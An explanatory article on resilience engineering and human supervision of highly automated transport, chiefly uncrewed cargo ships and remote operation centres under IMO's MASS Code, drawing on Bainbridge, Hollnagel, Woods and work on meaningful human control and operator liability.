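# Resilience engineering and human control of highly automated transport

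## Automated transport, its human supervisors and the idea of resilience

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how people and machines together keep a system working when events depart from the plan. It grew out of the study of control rooms in the years after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and researchers have since applied it to hospitals, aviation and, from about 2010, shipping. It matters for vehicles that steer themselves while a person watches, because that person has to deal with whatever the designers did not plan for.

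In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed cargo ship meets a sailing race while crossing a fjord. The ship's software follows a planned route, tracks other vessels by radar and camera, and gives way to them under the international collision rules. Forty boats are tacking across the whole width of the fairway, and the software can find no course that satisfies its rules, so it slows the ship, holds position and raises an alarm in a control room on land. An operator there, who has been monitoring three other ships, now has to work out what is happening, get the ship past the race and hand it back to the software. *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) describes the same general sequence as the current operating model for uncrewed ships, in which software that fails to solve a navigation problem puts the ship into a fail-safe state until someone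 on shore has resolved it.

The room on land is a remote operation centre, which older papers call a shore control centre. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, defines it broadly in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* as a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. Part of the attraction is economic. Krogness's July 2026 article, *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, reports that Norwegian research projects aim for one crew to oversee several ships. In normal running, the crew sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship gets into difficulty, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over responsibility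 for some of them.

That last provision needs the most attention, and nobody has much experience of it. When Veitch and colleagues looked for such centres in 2021, they found only a handful, none with a proven way of working. Their own design was for a single operator, and they treated the supervision of several ships as a later goal, once one operator could handle one ship at an acceptable risk. IMO is also cautious about this. If a national authority has approved a centre's operators to control one ship, it may have to review that approval before the centre takes on a second. More capable software does not eliminate the centre either. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* includes the argument that the Code in effect obliges designers to consider a remote centre whether the ship is autonomous or remotely operated.

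### What "highly automated" means

Transport is highly automated, in the sense that matters here, when software does the continuous work of steering and controlling speed while people supervise it or stand ready to step in. Each industry has its own way of marking the steps towards that condition. For ships, the four degrees of autonomy in IMO's *Autonomous shipping* are the most familiar scale:

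- Degree one: seafarers on board run the ship, with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times.
- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, but seafarers on board can take over.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

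IMO drew up the numbered degrees as categories for a review of its existing rules. It stated that they form no hierarchy and noted that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. The ship in the fjord, for example, is at degree four while the software steers and at degree three once the operator has the controls. In the newer MASS Code, IMO instead considers each function separately. A ship falls under the Code when autonomous or remote technology supplements or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do to conduct the ship, not merely because it carries a lot of automation.

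The commonly used scale of automation for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and has six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but at either level the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself under stated conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop, so no driver needs to be ready to take over within the stated conditions. At level 5 the car can drive itself without being limited to particular conditions.

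IMO's degrees mostly describe where the crew is and who holds the controls, while the SAE levels depend on who has to cope when the automation reaches its limits. The SAE distinction is more useful for studying human supervisors. By that criterion, the fjord ship resembles a level 4 car because it reaches a safe state unaided and then needs a person to get it moving again.

Few ships carried cargo without a crew at the end of 2026. The all-electric *Marit* can cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board, but Krogness reports that in July it still had a crew of two who could take control while it awaited final approval. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, calls the crewless ocean freighter a longer-term technical and regulatory challenge and finds that the current market is for small uncrewed vessels that survey the seabed and inspect pipelines and cables. The 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* is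 one of these. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) describes a centre for a fleet of such vessels, whose pilots are certified master mariners. The next step for large ships is probably a partial one. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), four companies are studying an ore carrier whose officers could leave the bridge empty only in low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage.

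According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Under the Code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from land.

Other forms of transport have gone further in automating passenger services, but people still supervise them, on board or remotely. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. The American company Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars, and remote staff answer the software's queries in uncertain situations. Large airliners spend most of each flight on autopilot but still carry two pilots to supervise it.

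### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the person supervising it. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble. They also still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of duties, which come down to watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

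Taking over is hard for several reasons, and automation makes each of them worse. Physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who spends long enough watching becomes an inexperienced one. Knowledge also deteriorates, because people most easily retrieve what they use most often, and they only come to understand a system by acting on it and seeing what happens. Takeovers are also usually needed when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than average when the operator has less.

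Operators also need to know what is happening right now. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator of the fjord ship is instead alerted by an alarm, and has very little information to act on in the first minute, however good the screens are.

Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms stop working. A deeper difficulty is that a person cannot check in real time whether a system is deciding correctly if it was installed because it decides better or faster than a person. They can at best judge whether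 its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Under the new Code described in Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), the crews of such ships, on board and ashore, are still expected to be able to verify the decisions that the system initiates.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because operators no longer learn anything from the work itself. The automated plants of the early 1980s were, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would not have those skills. A survey company that staffs its control room with master mariners relies on the same kind of experience today, but it is less clear where the master mariners of 2050 will have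 learned to handle a ship.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper that bases its argument on a small number of studies of plant operators, laboratory work on attention and the author's acquaintance with industry. It contains no new measurements. Veitch and colleagues see the same irony emerging in shore control, but in 2021 this was a prediction, since the operators in question did not yet exist. The argument is persuasive as an account of mechanisms, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the effects will be at sea.

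Their size will depend in part on whether the system can simply stop, a question Bainbridge did discuss. Where a shutdown is easy and cheap, it is sensible to automate it, which gives the operator time to think. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it has to be stabilised. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, no person can help, and Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, or not building the system if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Trains are well placed because they can usually brake to a halt on their own track. Ships fall in between, since a stopped ship mostly just drifts in open water but obstructs other traffic in a narrow fairway.

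### From control rooms to resilience engineering

In the same year, 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods published the paper that gave cognitive systems engineering its name. Three Mile Island influenced this work too, because existing theories of safety could not explain how trained operators had been so confused about the state of their reactor. Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying the human and the machine as one unit rather than separately. They called this unit a joint cognitive system, which perceives, decides and acts. On this view, it makes more sense to examine how the operator and the software handled the sailing race together, including what the software showed the operator and when, than to ask which of them handled it badly.

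Resilience engineering came out of this work. Fourteen safety researchers met for its first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and a founding volume of essays followed in 2006. *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years (Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025), describes the field as partly a reaction against accident models in which one failure leads to the next in a straight line. At first the group thought of resilience as an organisation's ability to keep or recover a stable state through a major mishap. They have since described it as something a system does rather than something it has.

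Hollnagel's 2011 definition reflects the change. A resilient system can "adjust its functioning prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances", and so keep up its required operations in both expected and unexpected conditions. The system may therefore adjust before any trouble starts, and its resilience is judged by whether required operations continue, which is a broader criterion than whether anyone gets hurt.

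Hollnagel also set out four abilities that resilient performance needs, at first under the name of cornerstones and later of potentials. The fjord ship supplies an example of each:

- Responding, or knowing what to do: the operator takes the controls and brings the ship clear of the race.
- Monitoring, or knowing what to look for: the operator follows the ship's position, the traffic around it and the quality of the data link.
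- Anticipating, or knowing what to expect: a planner spots the race in a local notice the day before and moves the crossing to the evening.
- Learning, or knowing what has happened: the company goes through the incident afterwards and changes how it plans its summer crossings.

The abilities depend on one another. The planner who moved the crossing, for example, had presumably learned something from an earlier summer. Herrera and colleagues point out that Hollnagel based the list on pragmatic reasoning rather than empirical data, and that he later saw a need to add more abilities, including planning and communicating. The list is therefore best treated as an orderly set of questions to ask an organisation rather than as an established theory.

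### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Anyone who asks an organisation those questions will soon get two sets of answers. Work-as-imagined is how designers, managers and rule-makers suppose people work, and work-as-done is how people actually work. The gap between the two was one of the early concerns of resilience engineering. Bainbridge had already given a good example, an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

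A manager could call the night shift's use of manual control indiscipline. Bainbridge read it as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since operators who stay in practice know that they can take over if they must. Both readings may be right, and the plant may well have run less efficiently at night. But an engineer who knew only the official procedure would have credited the automation with results that the night shift was producing by hand, and would not have known why those operators were still good at controlling the plant manually.

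The difficulty is greater for a remote operation centre, because the work is so new that most of it is still imagined. Veitch and colleagues therefore watched people in comparable jobs. They visited the remote control tower at Bodø in northern Norway, where air traffic controllers handle aircraft at distant airports, and saw controllers turn on the ambient sound to hear the engines. A task analysis of air traffic control might have missed this need. The researchers concluded that sound may matter a good deal to people who supervise a vehicle remotely.

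### Four meanings of resilience

By 2015 the word "resilience" was widely used, and people meant different things by it. Woods (2015) called it "hyper-popular" and sorted its uses into four basic concepts.

One meaning of resilience is rebound, the return to normal after a shock. For example, a ship loses its data link for ten minutes, regains it and resumes its timetable. Another is robustness, the capacity to absorb a wider range of disturbances without any change in performance. If a ship has a second radar, for example, losing the first makes no difference. Robustness works for disturbances that someone anticipated. The fallback states in the MASS Code are largely a form of robustness, since IMO intends them for failures or conditions that designers have identified during design.

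The third concept is graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch its performance when a surprise takes it past the limits it was designed for. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. The ship that stops at the race and stays there until its batteries run down is brittle. If its operator finds an unplanned way through, the system has shown graceful extensibility. Sustained adaptability, the last of the four, concerns whether the company, the port and the authorities around the ship will still be able to stretch in ten years, when the traffic, the software and the staff have all changed.

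Woods holds that resilience engineering should focus on graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability, and that calling robustness "resilience" is misleading when it already has its own name. But Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* presents all four concepts as desirable outcomes for military systems. Woods's stricter usage is more helpful for transport, because regulators and engineers already know how to ask for a second radar but have far less practice in asking what will happen when a second radar would not help.

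### Reliable, safe and resilient

Resilience is also easy to confuse with reliability and safety, and the ship at the sailing race helps distinguish them. Suppose its engine, sensors, software and data link all work exactly as specified. In the Code, IMO defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function, so nothing has failed and the ship is reliable. But it is not safe, because it is sitting still in a fairway with a tanker coming up astern and a current setting it towards a shoal. IMO's term "systemic failure" fits this case. It covers events that arise from flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions among its parts, and not only from the malfunction of one component.

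If the race were held the following week, the same ship would cross an empty fjord and arrive on time. The crossing would be reliable and safe, but it would reveal nothing about the ship's resilience. That shows only when the race is under way and the operator calls the vessel traffic service, has the tanker slow down, and moves slowly to an anchorage that appears in no plan. Resilience doesn't guarantee safety either. An operator under pressure to deliver could skilfully steer the ship between the yachts and arrive on schedule, which would frighten forty crews but still sustain required operations, in line with Hollnagel's definition.

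### The claim

No designer can foresee everything that an automated ship, aircraft, train or car will meet. Transport must therefore preserve people's ability to adapt.

Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that every system has finite resources and works in changing conditions, so every system has limits and will sooner or later meet events outside them. Better probability estimates do not solve this problem, because such events show that the designers' model of the world, on which the estimates depend, was wrong. Woods adds that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge of them realise. Staff make up for the system's shortcomings unnoticed, so operations look smooth, and managers under pressure to produce may then cut the resources that made them smooth.

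The second sentence follows from the first only if two further conditions hold. People at a screen on land must be able to adapt in the time available, and Bainbridge gave good reasons to fear that automation erodes that ability. Their adaptations must also prevent more harm than they cause. Someone who doubted either point could accept that surprises are inevitable and still prefer to spend the money on safer ways of stopping.

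## What it means for people to be in control

Whether people on land can adapt in time depends partly on what it means for them to be in control. In everyday speech, the person in control of a vehicle is the one steering it. By that standard, nobody controls the fjord ship for most of its crossing, and the operator gains control as soon as the software hands over the steering, even if the operator understands little of what is happening.

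Resilience engineers define control by what happens to the ship. Hollnagel and Woods described it in 2005 as "the ability to direct and manage the development of events", and especially to make up for disturbances effectively and in time. Praetorius (2014), in *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS)*, applied this definition to the shore stations that advise ships by radio. On this view, the operator and the software form a joint cognitive system, which is in control as long as it keeps events within acceptable bounds, such as a minimum distance from other vessels and a minimum depth of water under the keel. Steering by hand is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

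Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model breaks control down into three parts. The construct is the system's current picture of the situation. Competence is the range of actions open to it. Control, in a narrower sense, is how it chooses among them. The parts form a cycle. The operator and the software act on their current picture, the ship and the traffic respond, and the response either confirms the picture or gives them reason to revise it.

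Two kinds of correction keep the cycle going. Feedback control corrects a difference that has already appeared, as when the autopilot turns the ship back after it has drifted thirty metres off its track. Feedforward control corrects for a difference that someone expects, as when the operator steers a little upstream before the ship reaches a known current. A heavy ship responds slowly to its rudder, so an operator who relies on feedback alone will usually be late. The operator still needs feedback to notice when a prediction is wrong.

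### Four modes of control

Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control, some more orderly than others. The table follows the version in Praetorius's thesis, which draws on Hollnagel and Woods.

| Mode | Time, as the operator feels it | Goals in view | Basis for the next action | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Too little | One | Close to random | Rudimentary |
| Opportunistic | Just enough | One or two, perhaps competing | Habit or association | Concrete |
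| Tactical | Enough | Several, within limits | Plans, rules and procedures | Detailed |
| Strategic | Plenty | Several | Models and predictions | Elaborate |

Suppose the fjord ship is heading north and a car ferry crosses its path from the right. Under the collision rules, the fjord ship has to give way.

In the strategic mode, the operator starts the previous afternoon by comparing the planned crossing with the ferry timetable, the weather forecast and the state of the batteries. The operator then delays the ship's departure by twelve minutes, so that it will not meet the ferry if everything runs on time.

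But the ferry is running late, so they do meet. With fifteen minutes to act, the operator can work tactically. The rule is to keep clear of the other vessel and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead of it. The operator checks that there is room to starboard, turns the ship that way early, and then monitors whether the distance increases as the ship passes behind the ferry.

The operator has four minutes left, has just come from a problem on another ship, and is working opportunistically. The ferry fills the forward camera view. Slowing down worked last time, so the operator slows down without looking astern, where a tug is approaching.

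With forty seconds left, the operator is scrambled. The operator orders full astern but sees no change, because the ship takes more than forty seconds to respond. The operator then tries a turn, cancels it and starts calling the ferry on the radio. Each action interrupts the previous one before it can take effect.

These modes describe how orderly the choice of action is, not how well things turn out. A scrambled operator may still miss the ferry by luck, and a steering gear fault may cause a tactical one to hit it. The mode depends on how much time the operator feels there is, so an observer cannot judge it from the clock alone. With four minutes left, a novice might be scrambled while someone with twenty years on ferries is still working to a plan. Strategic control is not always the right aim, because it takes time that an operator in a close encounter does not have. Hollnagel and Woods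 thought that most human performance mixes the opportunistic and tactical modes.

On an autonomous ship, software that follows the collision rules already does the tactical work, and it calls in an operator when the rules don't determine what to do. The operator therefore joins when rules and procedures are least useful, and has to build a picture of the situation from scratch. Unless the ship can wait safely, the operator will probably start in the opportunistic mode at best.

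### The vessel traffic study

Vessel traffic services are older than remote operation centres, and their operators do much of the same work. They work on land, follow ships on radar and electronic charts, and talk to the crews by radio, but the ships' masters make the navigational decisions.

In *Control and resilience within the maritime traffic management domain*, Praetorius and Hollnagel (2014) used the four modes to analyse this work. The twenty participants were fifteen traffic service operators, two supervisors and three pilots, who had all been seafarers and had at least two years' experience of vessel traffic services. Researchers spent about four hours at each of three centres (IJmuiden and the Hook of Holland in the Netherlands, and Sound VTS) and watched work at a fourth, VTS West Coast, over two days. They also held eight interviews with staff from two centres, and a two-hour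 group discussion in Turku, Finland, with eight operators who were training to be instructors. They then sorted the notes and transcripts into categories, which they related to control and resilience.

Praetorius and Hollnagel concluded that the services kept control through a mixture of the opportunistic and tactical modes, and that the organisations above them only partly supported strategic control. Praetorius's thesis, which summarises an earlier manuscript of the article, emphasises the opportunistic mode more. Operators mostly recognised patterns in the traffic from experience and acted on whatever stood out. Their tactical control came mainly from standard reporting procedures. But ships did not have to report until thirty minutes before they entered the area, so operators could not look far ahead, and other services did most of the planning. One operator told Praetorius that "the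 work and conditions are controlling you."

Two features of the work could push operators into the scrambled mode. Some ship data took several minutes to update, so the operators could be acting on outdated information. They also had no legal authority to direct traffic. If a ship lost power and drifted in the fairway, they could warn other ships but could not order them out of the way.

Their tools did not always help. Praetorius cites experiments by Wiersma and colleagues in which the display predicted a ship's path one minute ahead, while the operators were making decisions over five to fifteen minutes. Checking only the accuracy of the prediction would not have revealed this mismatch.

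An air traffic controller monitors the traffic, keeps aircraft apart, routes them and plans capacity. At sea, ships handle their own separation and routing, and pilots and ships do most of the capacity planning. An equally skilled person would have less chance of tactical control in a vessel traffic centre than in an air traffic centre, because the law gives that person fewer powers. Praetorius did not conclude that shipping should copy aviation. Centralised systems are predictable, but a disruption at one point can affect all the traffic, and they may adapt poorly to surprises.

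The study is better evidence of how operators worked than of what kept traffic safe. The researchers visited a few centres in northern Europe and decided themselves which mode each activity belonged to. They did not compare accident rates, so their results don't show whether more tactical control would have prevented collisions.

These results may not apply directly to automated ships, because every large ship in these areas had a bridge crew who could reject bad advice from the shore. The operator of an uncrewed ship has the authority that the traffic operators lacked, which may allow more tactical control, but has no crew aboard to catch a mistake. It is not clear which difference matters more. The finding most likely to apply to automated ships is that operators' control depends on how early they receive information and what they are allowed to do with it, as well as on their skill.

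### Meaningful human control

A joint system can be in control in Hollnagel's sense and still do things nobody should want. For example, an operator who steers skilfully through forty racing yachts to protect the timetable may be in tactical control throughout. Meaningful human control adds requirements about whose reasons the system follows and who can answer for the result.

The term "meaningful human control" became widely known through the debate over autonomous weapons. In a 2015 open letter, researchers and entrepreneurs called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) apply the idea to road traffic through two conditions, tracking and tracing.

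Tracking means that the system's behaviour follows relevant human reasons. Some are fundamental, such as not harming people, and others are more personal, such as wanting a comfortable ride. People can build these reasons into the system long before a journey. For example, if a car's sensors work poorly in low light, its designers can restrict automated driving to daylight.

Tracing means that at least one person oversees the system, directly or indirectly, and is responsible for what it does. That person may be a passenger, an employee in a control centre or, less directly, a designer. In Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's 2018 philosophical account, the person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects, so formally assigning someone responsibility is not enough.

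Calvert and colleagues give the example of an automated car blocked by double-parked cars. It could pass them only by crossing a solid line, which its safety settings forbid, so it stops. Staff at a traffic management centre can look at the situation and give the car permission to cross. The car then follows a human judgement about when crossing the line is acceptable, and someone can explain that judgement afterwards.

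Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, extended the approach to autonomous systems of every kind. Researchers had been developing the concept in directions that seemed to diverge, so Calvert drew a set of operational principles from their work. The framework divides a system into generic parts and relates them to people and processes at different distances from the technology. On the fjord ship, the remote operator would be closest to the technology, followed by the manager who decides how many ships each operator watches, and then the authority that approves the arrangement. Calvert developed the framework by conceptual synthesis, so although it can help identify the people who shaped an outcome, it does not show that ships designed this way have fewer accidents.

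Stig Ole Johnsen and Gunhild Sætren, who work on safety in Norway, focus more on what the operator needs. They helped edit *Safety by Design*, and Routledge credits Johnsen and Jooyoung Park with its chapter on engineering meaningful human control. In *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an Ocean Autonomy article based on that chapter, Sætren says such control takes "real authority, situational awareness, time, and the genuine ability to intervene". An emergency button only appears to give control if the person beside it cannot tell when to press it. Park adds that screens should let operators grasp the situation at a glance and see when the automation is nearing its limits.

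In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) connect meaningful human control with the human oversight that European Union rules on AI require. They consider both difficult to achieve because both depend on human strengths and weaknesses. SINTEF's *MAS* describes a related project that produced an updated version of CRIOP, a method for checking the design of control rooms.

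Sætren's list connects the two ideas of control. An operator who lacks time and awareness will be in the scrambled mode, and it makes little sense to hold an operator in that mode responsible.

### Twenty seconds and no view of the cause

A harder case tests both ideas. The fjord ship is approaching a quay where a ferry is moored. One of the ship's position sensors is faulty but still sends plausible readings, so the software calculates that the ship is farther from the quay than it is and does not slow down. A second sensor gives a different position, and an alarm on land displays "position mismatch". The ship will hit the ferry in twenty seconds. According to the job description, the operator is responsible for the ship's safe arrival.

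The control modes explain why the operator is unlikely to succeed. Drivers in takeover experiments often have their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds, but this operator also has to work out which position is right, and the ship needs much of the remaining time to respond to any order. A single well-practised action, such as an emergency stop, might raise the operator from the scrambled mode to the opportunistic one, but it won't help if the ship needs thirty seconds to stop. The real opportunities for control came earlier, when engineers decided how large a mismatch should set off the alarm and planners chose the speed of approach.

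Tracking has also failed, because everyone involved wanted the ship to avoid the ferry and the ship's behaviour did not match that intention. Tracing is less clear-cut. The operator had neither the understanding nor the means to change the outcome, so an investigator has to look further, to the engineers who let one sensor govern the approach, the managers who accepted the alarm design and the authority that approved it. The investigator risks stopping at the operator because that name is on the roster, or spreading responsibility over so many people that none of them feels obliged to answer for the outcome.

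Ocean Autonomy cites US Airways Flight 1549 as its example of well-engineered human control. The pilots landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both engines. They had about three and a half minutes, ten times as long as the operator in this case. They also knew what had happened, had undisputed authority over the aircraft and benefited from decades of work on cockpit design and crew training. Their success is therefore a poor reason to expect the same of someone who has none of these advantages.

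If the software stopped the ship automatically as soon as the sensors disagreed, the joint system would stay in control even if the operator did nothing. Human control could also be meaningful, provided that the people who chose the automatic stop understood its effects and could answer for them. Such a stop fits Bainbridge's advice to automate the response when a failure unfolds within seconds. Neither joint control nor meaningful human control requires a person to operate the controls at every moment, but both make it hard to defend a design in which the last safeguard is a person who acts too late.

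An engineer can use the control modes to work out how much earlier the alarm should come. Tracing can't provide that figure, but it helps in deciding who owes the ferry's owners an explanation, which the control modes can't settle.

### Who answers for an uncrewed ship

Shipping law has long put the master in charge. IMO has kept a human master for autonomous ships in every mode of operation. The adopted MASS Code, contained in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets conditions for command from land. The master should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any time. A master who takes over should have enough time to understand the situation first. The chapter on manning sets no limit on how many ships one master may command.

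Remote operators should at least meet the international qualification standards for seafarers, and should always be "able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility. The override should be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. A company should not give remote operators any task they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre.

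Under these provisions, the twenty-second case is more a failure of the arrangement than of the operator. But IMO does not specify how much time is "ample". It also expects operators to be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", which is a demanding standard. An employer could blame the operator by quoting that requirement and omitting the one about time.

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls the underlying problem a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to exercise that responsibility. For example, the law of the sea expects masters to help people in danger at sea, but a master on land can do so only if the ship has equipment that works without a crew. The gap also matters to the country whose flag the ship flies, which must exercise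 effective control over its ships and ensure that each one has a qualified master. It is doubtful that appointing someone who cannot intervene would meet that duty.

Leite Neves da Luz also separates the master's operational responsibility from legal liability. The Code leaves liability to other law, including who pays for the damaged ferry and whether anyone faces prosecution. It does make it easier to find out what happened, because companies should keep the ship's data for at least thirty days, in enough detail to reconstruct both remote commands and automated decisions. Software should also be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. These records could clear an operator, but an employer with better lawyers could also use them selectively.

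The Code is still voluntary, and according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, well above the size of a survey vessel such as *Reach Remote 1*. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. IMO planned to start work in December 2026 on a framework for a trial period, in which governments and companies would gain experience with the Code before it becomes binding. Leite Neves da Luz wants that period to include attempted overrides under time pressure and transfers of command between centres, because counting voyages without casualties would show little about whether masters can use their authority.

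Calvert and colleagues noted that the driver of an automated car in 2023 was always responsible and had to intervene at once when necessary. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes this for vehicles that the government authorises as self-driving. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. If the car needs that person to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and allow enough time to respond, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the way the car drives itself. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

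A user-in-charge who received no proper warning would have a defence that the MASS Code does not offer a ship's master. The comparison is imperfect because the Act deals with criminal offences and the Code with safety standards. Still, the British rule is the better model for the twenty-second case because it makes a person's liability depend on how much time they had. Shipping could adopt the same principle without abolishing the role of master.

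### Does resilience put the burden on operators?

Some safety researchers object on moral grounds to the language of resilience. Johan Bergström and colleagues reviewed the safety literature on resilience in 2015 and found that researchers typically expected individuals, either on the front line or in management, to be resilient. Researchers described modern systems as complex and therefore inherently risky, and looked to these individuals to adapt so that the systems could keep running. Bergström and colleagues asked whether resilience should be a basis for moral judgement at all. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, has raised the related concern that praising adaptation shifts responsibility onto front-line staff. If adapting well is a virtue, an operator who fails to adapt has fallen short, and the organisation that created the need to adapt may escape attention.

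This could happen at the fjord company. Operators rescue the ship from awkward situations five times in one summer. The managers praise them, put off the software update and decide that the night shift can manage with one fewer person. The sixth time, the operator fails, and the investigators point out that colleagues had coped with the same problem five times.

Traces of the pattern appear in the vessel traffic services. Operators kept a closer eye on "hot spots" where incidents were common, but Praetorius found no sign that the centres had built such strategies into their procedures or certification. At a busy river centre, where managers had changed the way ships took on pilots, one operator described days when the staff thought, "we had a guardian angel today", and added that they had to get used to the new situation. These remarks come from a small number of interviews and do not establish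 that resilience engineering caused the problem, but they illustrate how staff can be left to deal with the problems caused by a decision made elsewhere.

Defenders of resilience engineering can reply that they study adaptation to expose such drawbacks. Woods, for example, warned about managers who cut the resources that keep operations running smoothly. The concept of a joint cognitive system is also poorly suited to blaming individuals, since it treats the operator's performance as inseparable from the screens, staffing and rules. Accordingly, Praetorius recommended a clearer role for the traffic services, earlier information and procedures that include the operators' own strategies, rather than more adaptable operators.

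Johnsen similarly argues that accident investigations should start with human error, not end with it. Ocean Autonomy reports research that links about 40 to 50 percent of adverse events to weaknesses in design, procedures or technology. The figure depends heavily on how investigators classify causes, but an investigation that stops at the operator is unlikely to find such weaknesses.

This is a good defence of the theory but a less convincing forecast of what companies will do, because praising operators is free while hiring a second one means paying another salary. A company that says it relies on its operators' resilience should therefore be able to state how much time, what information and what authority it has given them for each thing it expects them to handle. Regulators have a reason to ask, because IMO rules out assigning operators tasks they cannot carry out from the centre and provides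 that companies consider the emotional pressure on the people involved. Operators also need protection when they stop the ship instead of improvising. Without it, an operator who halts a delivery for two hours may face more questions than one who takes a risk and avoids an accident.

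## Monitoring automated vehicles from a distance

An operator who has not noticed that anything is changing can make little use of time or authority. Noticing change is the part of resilient performance that Hollnagel calls monitoring. Hollnagel (2010) asks how well an organisation can detect changes in its working conditions that may affect what it is doing or intends to do. Such changes can also start inside the organisation, so Hollnagel (2020) describes monitoring as covering what happens "externally and internally".

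For the fjord ship, this means watching the environment, the automation and the system's remaining capacity. The environment includes traffic, wind and current. Watching the automation means knowing what the software has detected, which mode it is in and what it will do next. Remaining capacity is what the system has left to deal with trouble, such as battery charge, working backups, a strong data link and an operator who could cope with one more problem. This capacity is easy to overlook because it can shrink for hours while the ship sails normally.

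Monitoring overlaps with vigilance and situation awareness but is broader than either. Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention over time. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) repeats the standard definition of situation awareness, which is perceiving what is in the surroundings (level 1), comprehending what it means (level 2) and projecting what will happen next (level 3). An operator who is wide awake at three in the morning and knows that a ferry will cross ahead in six minutes has both. The operator will not learn from either that the colleague who takes over extra ships in an emergency has gone home ill, so somebody has to decide beforehand that the control room should keep track of this.

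Hollnagel (2010) therefore also asks how an organisation chose its indicators, when it revises them, and how long it takes to interpret a measurement. Lagging indicators record what has already happened, such as the number of groundings last year. Leading indicators, which might include the distance at which a ship passes shoals, are supposed to change before something goes wrong. They are more useful if they work, but a company can only show that they do by comparing them with later accidents, and uncrewed ships have made too few voyages for that.

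### What the operator loses on land

Seafarers talk of "ship sense", a feel for the vessel that comes from being aboard. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) points out that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on technology. An officer on the bridge can feel through the deck that the engine is running differently, and can tell from the way the bow slams that the ship is going too fast for the waves. The officer can also hear a fog signal while writing in the log, and see a yacht's crew preparing to tack, which radar does not show.

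The officer did not have to ask for any of these cues, and none of them came through the ship's computers. An operator on land notices a cue only if the ship has a sensor that picks it up, the link has enough bandwidth for the data, and the operator is looking at the right screen. If any of these conditions is not met, the operator may have no sign that something is missing, since a quiet ship and a failed microphone both leave the control room silent.

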